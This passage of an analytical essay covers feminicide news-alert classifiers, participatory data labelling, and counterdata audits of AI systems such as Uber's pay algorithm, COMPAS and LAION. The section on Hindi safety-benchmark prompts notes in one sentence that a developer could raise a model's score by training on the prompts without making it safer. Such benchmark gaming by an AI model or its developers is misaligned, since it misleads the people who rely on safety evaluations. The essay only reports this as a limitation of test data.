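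The cases the models search for also do not quite match those the groups record. The team did not label race in the Policy Forum's articles because it was hard to infer from most of them. The model therefore searches for women killed by police and cannot learn to identify Black women, and the researchers could not test how well it performed for Black women in particular. The Sovereign Bodies Institute's model was trained mainly on articles that explicitly mentioned the movement, so it may miss a death that a reporter treated as an ordinary homicide.

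### Labelling the news together

A classifier depends on the people who label its examples. AI companies often hand this work to anonymous, poorly paid workers who have no say in the categories. Gao and colleagues took a different approach to labeling when they studied whether technology could help journalists report gender-related violence more responsibly, for instance by pointing out language that blames the victim.

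Between December 2024 and October 2025, 79 activists, journalists and researchers from 35 countries took part. Fifty of them attended an opening workshop in English, Spanish and Portuguese, where small groups labelled good and bad reporting practices in articles and discussed the labels. The researchers had drafted the list of practices but invited participants to change it. Spanish speakers, for example, asked to add a category for passive sentences that excuse the killer.

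The researchers planned a single list in three languages but soon found problems with it. One English example of sensational language, "passionate outburst", became *crimen pasional* in Spanish, a term that people have historically used to excuse feminicides. Participants also disagreed about whether a report should give the exact location of a crime, because norms differ between countries. The researchers therefore held separate workshops in 2025, with 31 people in Spanish and 14 in English.

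They were now aiming for a "tactical consensus", which only had to hold within one context and be consistent enough to build technology on. The Spanish speakers, who were mostly from Latin America, reached agreement fairly well. The English speakers came from places as far apart as Nepal and Kenya and found it much harder to agree on categories. Language had served as a rough substitute for shared regional experience, which worked badly for English. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the participants' shared feminist commitments made agreement easier, so the method remains untested among people who disagree about the politics.

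After the workshops, 28 participants each labelled between 1 and 60 more articles on their own. The researchers did not want to rely on unpaid work, which favours people who can afford to do it, or to pay per article, which ignores how long someone spends on a distressing one. They paid everyone at this stage $40, plus $50 to $150 for those who labelled at least five articles. Participants in the 2025 workshops received $60, or $100 if they led a group, while the opening workshop was unpaid.

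This compromise still partly rewards volume. The researchers also set the amounts without asking the participants, reasoning that university budgets and payment rules left participants little to influence. That is a reasonable excuse, but the participants, who shaped the categories, had no say over the money. Some payments arrived late, and researchers sometimes had to advance the funds themselves.

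The study reaches no conclusion on whether AI belongs in this work. Participants suggested many possible tools, but feared that AI would make stories more alike, take the humanity out of the writing and introduce false information. One hoped that building a tool would teach people to read the news critically, so that "the AI system itself may ultimately be unnecessary". Everyone who answered the feedback survey gave learning about feminist AI as a main reason for joining, so the group was probably more open to AI than activists in general.

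### New countries and new subjects

In 2022, Email Alerts worked only in English and Spanish. Data Against Feminicide has since run labelling workshops with five Brazilian human rights organisations and tried out its models with them. It has also begun working with Femicide Count Kenya on a Swahili model that other groups monitoring feminicide in Swahili could use.

Northeastern University's Counterdata Network, which works with Data Against Feminicide and D'Ignazio's lab, offers similar alerts to groups that track mass shootings, the criminalisation of pregnancy and anti-trans violence, as well as femicide. It trains classifiers for particular groups and is experimenting with automatically summarising stories and extracting their subjects and dates.

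Summaries would move the tools closer to the automation that the feminicide activists rejected. A summary could spare an activist the details of how a woman died, but it might also leave out the sentence that shows why her death was a feminicide. Activists could use summaries to discard irrelevant articles and still read the full reports of the cases they record.

Current language models can usually identify from context who killed whom, which the 2021 models often could not do. A system built on them would probably send fewer false alarms, but it would still miss whatever the news leaves out.

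### How much the tools help

The groups that monitor all feminicides have been enthusiastic about the alerts. Mujeres de Negro Rosario, in Argentina, called them "marvelous" and said they saved time and emotional strain. Dawn Wilcox of Women Count USA reported finding 38 cases in one week, "from sources I had never seen before". These groups also told the researchers that they found cases they would otherwise have missed. The browser highlighter helped groups in the United States and Latin America, including those for whom the alerts worked badly.

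These reports are good evidence that the tools are useful to some groups, but they do not show how useful. None of the studies compares activists who used the alerts with others who did not, or measures the hours spent on each case before and after. The praise also comes from partners in the project, and Wilcox's group helped label the articles that trained the English model, so it probably works unusually well for her.

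In a simple but better test, a group could continue its usual searches for a month while a second person worked only from the alerts, and then compare the two lists. This would show how many cases each method missed and how long each took. The extra work would fall on people who are already short of time, so the researchers would need to pay for it.

A group that starts using the alerts should record the date and, ideally, mark which cases it found only through them, because the additional news sources alone may raise its count.

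The tools also depend on a working source of news. Media Cloud, which supplied the articles, broke down in late 2021 and early 2022 and delivered nothing for more than three months, and many activists stopped using the system. The two-step models were tested live in December 2021, so the breakdown may also have reduced the number of articles they returned.

Other weaknesses are more lasting. Media Cloud mostly finds articles through RSS, a web feed format that fewer sites now offer. NewsCatcher charges for access, and Google decides which sources its alerts cover. The servers belong to researchers at MIT and Northeastern, and Bhargava and colleagues accept that it is unclear who should own and run the system in the long term. A group that relies on the alerts would be wise to keep doing some of its own searches and to stay in touch with people who send in cases.

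## Using counterdata to audit and contest AI systems

An algorithmic audit tests an automated system's behaviour or effects against a stated standard. The system's operator can carry it out, or outsiders can, with or without the operator's consent. *Data Feminism* treats audits and counterdata as separate activities. Its chapter *Collect, Analyze, Imagine, Teach* proposes four ways to challenge power: compile counterdata, analyse data to expose unequal outcomes (where D'Ignazio and Klein place audits), imagine a more ambitious goal than fairness, and teach a wider range of people to work with data.

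Their main example is ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS, software that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. It also required new data, because no existing dataset could show whether the scores were racially biased. The reporters assembled a dataset of about ten thousand defendants in one Florida county, showing who had reoffended within two years. After allowing for age, gender, criminal history and other factors, they found that Black defendants were 77 per cent more likely than white defendants to receive a higher score for violent reoffending. The software also wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often. Whether that counts as bias depends on the standard used, because error rates can differ between two groups even when a given score corresponds to the same risk in both.

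D'Ignazio and Klein compare the reporters' work with Gwendolyn Warren's on the Detroit road deaths and María Salguero's on feminicide. With this comparison, they themselves link counterdata to audits, although here they use the phrase "collecting missing data" rather than "counterdata".

They are also ambivalent about audits, and ask why anyone should settle for checking flawed systems afterwards when designers could aim for justice from the start. Suresh and colleagues make a similar criticism of fairness research, and offer their feminicide classifiers as an alternative. The criticism is fair for researchers who can choose what to build, but it applies less to a driver whose pay already depends on Uber's software, who had no part in designing it and can only check the results.

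In 2024 Klein and D'Ignazio wrote that many of these approaches still hold for AI, and cited a group that pools rideshare workers' data as one way to challenge corporate power. They did not set out in full why counterdata should help people contest an AI system. The argument below is an inference from their work and from audits by other researchers:

1. Operators hold the records of what their systems do to people.
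2. Operators may not collect or release the records that would show harm.
3. The people affected can assemble records of their own.
4. Those records can support a challenge to the system.

### Testing the premises

Operators usually have records of a system's decisions, but not always of the consequences. Uber has a record of every fare and every payment to a driver. But the company behind COMPAS had no need to know who later reoffended, which the police and courts record. A platform that closes a driver's account because its software judged a document to be forged may not know whether the document was genuine.

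There is good evidence that operators withhold relevant records. Uber's British drivers could see passengers' fares in their weekly earnings reports until the company changed its pricing in 2023. Uber also bars drivers from asking passengers what they paid. Governments can force companies to disclose data, but they may ask for the wrong data. Chicago keeps a register of rideshare deactivations, the platforms' term for closing a driver's account. ABC7 Chicago's *Uber deactivation blunder* (2026) found that alleged fraudulent information or documents accounted for just under 20 per cent of deactivations in 2024 and more than 41 per cent in 2026 so far. The register does not separate valid deactivations from mistaken ones, so the rise could mean more fraud or more errors.

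To assemble independent records, people need a legal or technical way to get the data, and usually an organisation. Drivers in Britain and the European Union have a legal right to a copy of their personal data. Tenants often have a harder time getting data. Landlords can buy screening services that rate applicants on eviction, arrest and credit records, and rejected applicants may not know that software scored them. Klein and D'Ignazio point out that tenants lack the data to check a landlord's history of unfair evictions.

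Good records do not guarantee a successful challenge. ProPublica's story led a New York City council member to propose a law on algorithmic accountability. The law, enacted in 2018, created a task force. But D'Ignazio and Klein warn that an institution with an interest in the status quo can dismiss any dataset as too small or messy and ask for more data. How easily it can do so depends partly on whether the records document a system's outcomes, its behaviour on a test, or the data that went into it.

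### Outcomes: what Uber pays its drivers

Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit run by the former Uber driver James Farrar, helps gig workers obtain the data that platforms hold about them. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, describe a two-year project with it to audit Uber's pay in Britain. Drivers authorised Worker Info Exchange to request their data from Uber, which typically answered each request with 40 to 45 files. The files had no trip numbers, so the researchers matched payments to trips by time. The dataset covered 258 drivers and more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

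The audit compared pay before and after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, which sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Uber counts a driver's time as work only when they are travelling to a passenger or carrying one. An employment tribunal also counted time spent waiting for a job, and the UK Supreme Court upheld its ruling in 2021.

| Average hourly pay, before drivers' costs | Year before | Year after | Change |
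|---|---|---|---|
| All drivers, including waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| All drivers, excluding waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |
| 114 drivers with records for both years | £18.52 | £17.07 | −8% |

The first two rows, which are adjusted for inflation, suggest that most of the fall came from drivers waiting longer for jobs, which Uber's definition of working time leaves out. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. Binns and colleagues say the fall was larger for this group than across all drivers, but that is true only under that definition.

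Uber had said that its share of fares was stable at 25 per cent. The mean share was still 25 per cent, but the median had risen to 29 per cent. On some trips Uber kept more than half the fare, while on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid, which pulled the mean down. Its share was highest on expensive trips. As a result, the amount it kept for each hour a driver spent on trips rose by 38 per cent, from £8.47 to £11.70, before its other costs. Many drivers who suspected that Uber was taking more from them were therefore right.

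The claim that pay became unpredictable is weaker. A model trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Yet a model trained on 2017 trips scored 0.79 on the same 2023 trips, and one trained on 2019 trips scored 0.83 on 2024 trips. If dynamic pricing had made drivers' experience useless for predicting pay, the older models should have failed too. Something peculiar to the data from around 2022, when Uber changed what its files contained, may explain part of the result.

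The 258 drivers were also volunteers, out of about 100,000 Uber drivers in Britain. Fifty-eight per cent of them were under 40, compared with 32 per cent of London's private hire drivers, though Binns and colleagues consider the sample only slightly younger than drivers in general. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing, because passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers also changed.

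The TUC, Britain's trade union federation, calls the study the most comprehensive British evidence on dynamic pay. The BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline* reports that Worker Info Exchange commissioned the study and that Uber said it did not recognise the figures. The drivers' data came from Uber's own systems, so the company would need to dispute the sample or the calculations.

Worker Info Exchange International has taken the dispute to court in Amsterdam, filing a claim for drivers in seven countries and alleging that British drivers have lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021 (Richardson, 2026, *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*). The claim also accuses Uber of breaching privacy laws (Booth, 2026, *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*). The claimants also object to Uber's earlier switch to fixing pay before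 each trip (Worker Info Exchange International, *Has Uber’s dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*). The audit cannot support the £5,300 figure on its own, because its main comparison starts in 2022 and does not establish cause.

A union in Colorado used a similar audit to lobby for a law. *FairFare* (Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes a web tool through which drivers share their trip records by linking their Uber accounts to a payroll data service. The tool collected records of 76,625 rides from 45 drivers. Uber kept an average of 30 per cent of the fare. Drivers who answered a survey had guessed 55 per cent, but the true figure for them was 33 per cent. The data corrected this overestimate and filled a gap in what Uber disclosed.

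The 30 per cent is not comparable with the British mean of 25 per cent. FairFare discards rides on which Uber lost money, which raises the average, whereas the British audit kept them.

Colorado's governor signed the law in June 2024. Since February 2025 it has required platforms to show drivers, after each trip, what the passenger paid and what the driver received, two figures the union had struggled to collect. The law sets no minimum pay and no limit on Uber's share. The union's organisers said that the data had prepared them for negotiations and influenced the wording of the bill. They found extreme cases, such as rides on which Uber kept 80 per cent, more useful than the averages. Calacci and colleagues could not trace any phrase in the law to their data. Their evidence of its influence comes from an interview with two organisers, who planned to keep working with the researchers and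 so had reason to speak well of the data.

### Test data: safety prompts in Hindi

Outsiders can also test a system without its operator's records. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor, 2026) studies Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation that builds datasets about online abuse. In 2024 ML Commons, a consortium of companies and academics, paid Tattle to write 2,000 Hindi prompts for a benchmark that tests the safety of language models. The prompts covered two of the benchmark's twelve hazards, hate and sex-related crimes.

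Tattle invited 23 people to write prompts instead of having existing English ones translated by machine. The participants, who included social workers, journalists and psychologists, used Hindi in their daily lives and had experienced such harms or worked closely with victims. They met online for six 90-minute workshops, where they discussed reported cases and stereotypes in small groups and built on one another's prompts.

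The contributors also argued that the hazard being tested should be sexual violence, not "sex-related crimes". Activists who record feminicide face the same choice, because a category based on crimes leaves out violence that the law does not punish.

If a model gives a dangerous answer to one of the prompts, anyone with access to the model can try to reproduce it. Test data is therefore strong evidence that a fault exists, but poor evidence of how often ordinary users encounter it, because the prompts are not a sample of real conversations. A developer could also improve a model's score by training it on the prompts, without making it much safer elsewhere. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues studied how people made the dataset, not how models performed on it, so their study does not show that the prompts changed any AI system.

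Calling the prompts counterdata stretches the term. They fill a gap that institutions neglected, but they do not record events, and the consortium that would use them also paid for them.

### Training data: LAION

Klein and D'Ignazio describe a case in which outsiders examined the data used to train AI models. The non-profit LAION published very large collections of links to captioned web images, which developers used to train image generators. Researchers documented misogynistic and racist material in such datasets, including images of rape and pornography, and LAION eventually withdrew its collections.

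According to Klein and D'Ignazio, teams led by Black women did this research first, but LAION took note only after white researchers at Stanford replicated it. They see this as part of a pattern in which the field dismisses Black women's findings until someone from a dominant group confirms them. That may well be right, but legal risk could also explain the timing of LAION's response, because the Stanford report concerned child sexual abuse material, which is illegal to possess.

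An audit of this kind can prove that a dataset contained harmful material, but showing that a particular model learned from that material and reproduces it requires testing the model itself. The method also works only if outsiders can see the data. LAION had published its collections, but a company that keeps its training data secret avoids this scrutiny, which gives developers a reason not to publish.

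### When the donors are not typical

Audits of outcomes often rely on volunteers, and people with a grievance have more reason to volunteer. In an invented example, a platform has 1,000 workers and deactivates 50 of them, or 5 per cent. A union asks all 1,000 workers to donate their records. If 40 per cent of the deactivated workers and 10 per cent of the others agree, the union receives records from 20 deactivated workers and 95 others. The deactivation rate in the sample is 20 out of 115, or 17 per cent, more than three times the true rate.

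A larger sample would not help. If there were 10,000 workers and they donated data at the same rates, 200 of the union's 1,150 donors would be deactivated workers, which is still 17 per cent.

The records can still prove a good deal. They document 20 deactivations, so at least 2 per cent of the workforce lost their accounts. They can show what reasons the platform gave and whether it followed its own rules in those cases. They may even support a comparison between groups. Suppose that the same 1,000 workers belong to two ethnic groups:

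| Illustrative figures | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 400 | 600 |
| Deactivated | 30 (7.5%) | 20 (3.3%) |
| Deactivated workers who donate (40%) | 12 | 8 |
| Other workers who donate (10%) | 37 | 58 |
| Deactivation rate in the sample | 24% | 12% |

Both rates in the sample are far too high, but the odds of deactivation in group A are 2.35 times those in group B in both the whole workforce (30/370 against 20/580) and the donated records (12/37 against 8/58). Medical researchers rely on the same fact when they compare people with and without a disease. The two ratios match only if group membership does not affect who donates. If the union is better known in group A, and deactivated workers there are especially likely to donate, the comparison will exaggerate the disparity.

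Some worker surveys include only people who have lost their accounts. Action Center on Race and the Economy's *Driven Out By AI* covers 727 deactivated drivers across the United States and describes a broken appeals process. In New York, the Taxi Workers Alliance surveyed 341 deactivated Uber and Lyft drivers, and more than two-thirds said they had received no notice (Wishnia, *NYC App-Based Drivers*). Khafagy (2025), in *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft’s ‘Unfair’ Driver Deactivation Practices*, reports that a civil rights group independently analysed the responses and that most of the drivers could not appeal successfully.

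Neither survey can show how common deactivation is. The New York figure may not hold for all deactivated drivers, since the drivers whom the companies treated worst may have been the most likely to respond. But at least 228 drivers reported losing access without notice, and if even a few are right, the companies do not always give notice.

Contested cases are useful in a similar way. Uber (2026) reports that a Canadian union has filed 5,128 cases over deactivations and other account problems since January 2022, and that 1,159 workers regained access. These figures show that the company has reversed its decisions more than a thousand times after a challenge, but they do not give an error rate for those decisions because the union handles only workers who come to it.

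Official totals can fill gaps in donated records. The Seattle Office of Labor Standards (2025) tells platforms to report summaries of deactivations and reinstatements. In the invented example, a report of 50 deactivations would show that the 17 per cent figure resulted from who donated records. It would also show that the union held records of 40 per cent of all cases, enough to seriously examine how the platform makes these decisions.

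### Exposure and token participation

Pooling workers' records creates a new file that someone could leak or misuse. Klein and D'Ignazio repeat their warning about the paradox of exposure, that being counted can endanger the people with the most to gain from it. They advise asking before any project whether a technical response is appropriate. Colorado drivers raised a similar concern when the researchers proposed that passengers scan a code in the car and enter their fare. The drivers objected that a passenger might complain and that Uber might then close their accounts, so the researchers dropped the plan.

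Both rideshare audits took precautions. The Oxford researchers removed names and replaced driver numbers with codes that only the driver or Worker Info Exchange could trace back. FairFare keeps names apart from trip records and deletes a driver's data on request. These measures protect drivers against leaks more than against retaliation. Uber already has the trip data, but it might not otherwise know who is helping to investigate it. In Britain it can probably tell, because it has to answer a request made on each driver's behalf. FairFare collects data through a payroll service, which is more discreet, though a court could still order that participants' names be disclosed.

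Participation can also be tokenistic. Klein and D'Ignazio cite Mona Sloane and colleagues, who argue that participation is not a "design fix" for machine learning, because researchers may extract people's knowledge, underfund their involvement or consult them too late. One response is to look at what participants changed. Colorado drivers blocked a method of collecting data. Fifteen British drivers helped choose what the Uber audit measured, including waiting time and the effect of turning down jobs. Tattle's contributors challenged the definition of a hazard.

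Tattle also paid them 1,200 rupees (about $13.50) an hour, roughly ten times the industry rate in India, shared out the leftover money and offered counselling. But its funder treated the work as a pilot, and Tattle doubted that anyone would pay for a larger dataset made this way.

Tattle found it harder to share control over how others would use its datasets. It wanted contributors to help decide, for example, whether social media companies should get its data for free. Most thought that Tattle should decide, though one pressed for more independence and control. Some did not regard online abuse as a priority because they faced physical violence in their work. The decisions stayed with Tattle because busy contributors declined to help govern the project, so it would be unfair to call it tokenistic.
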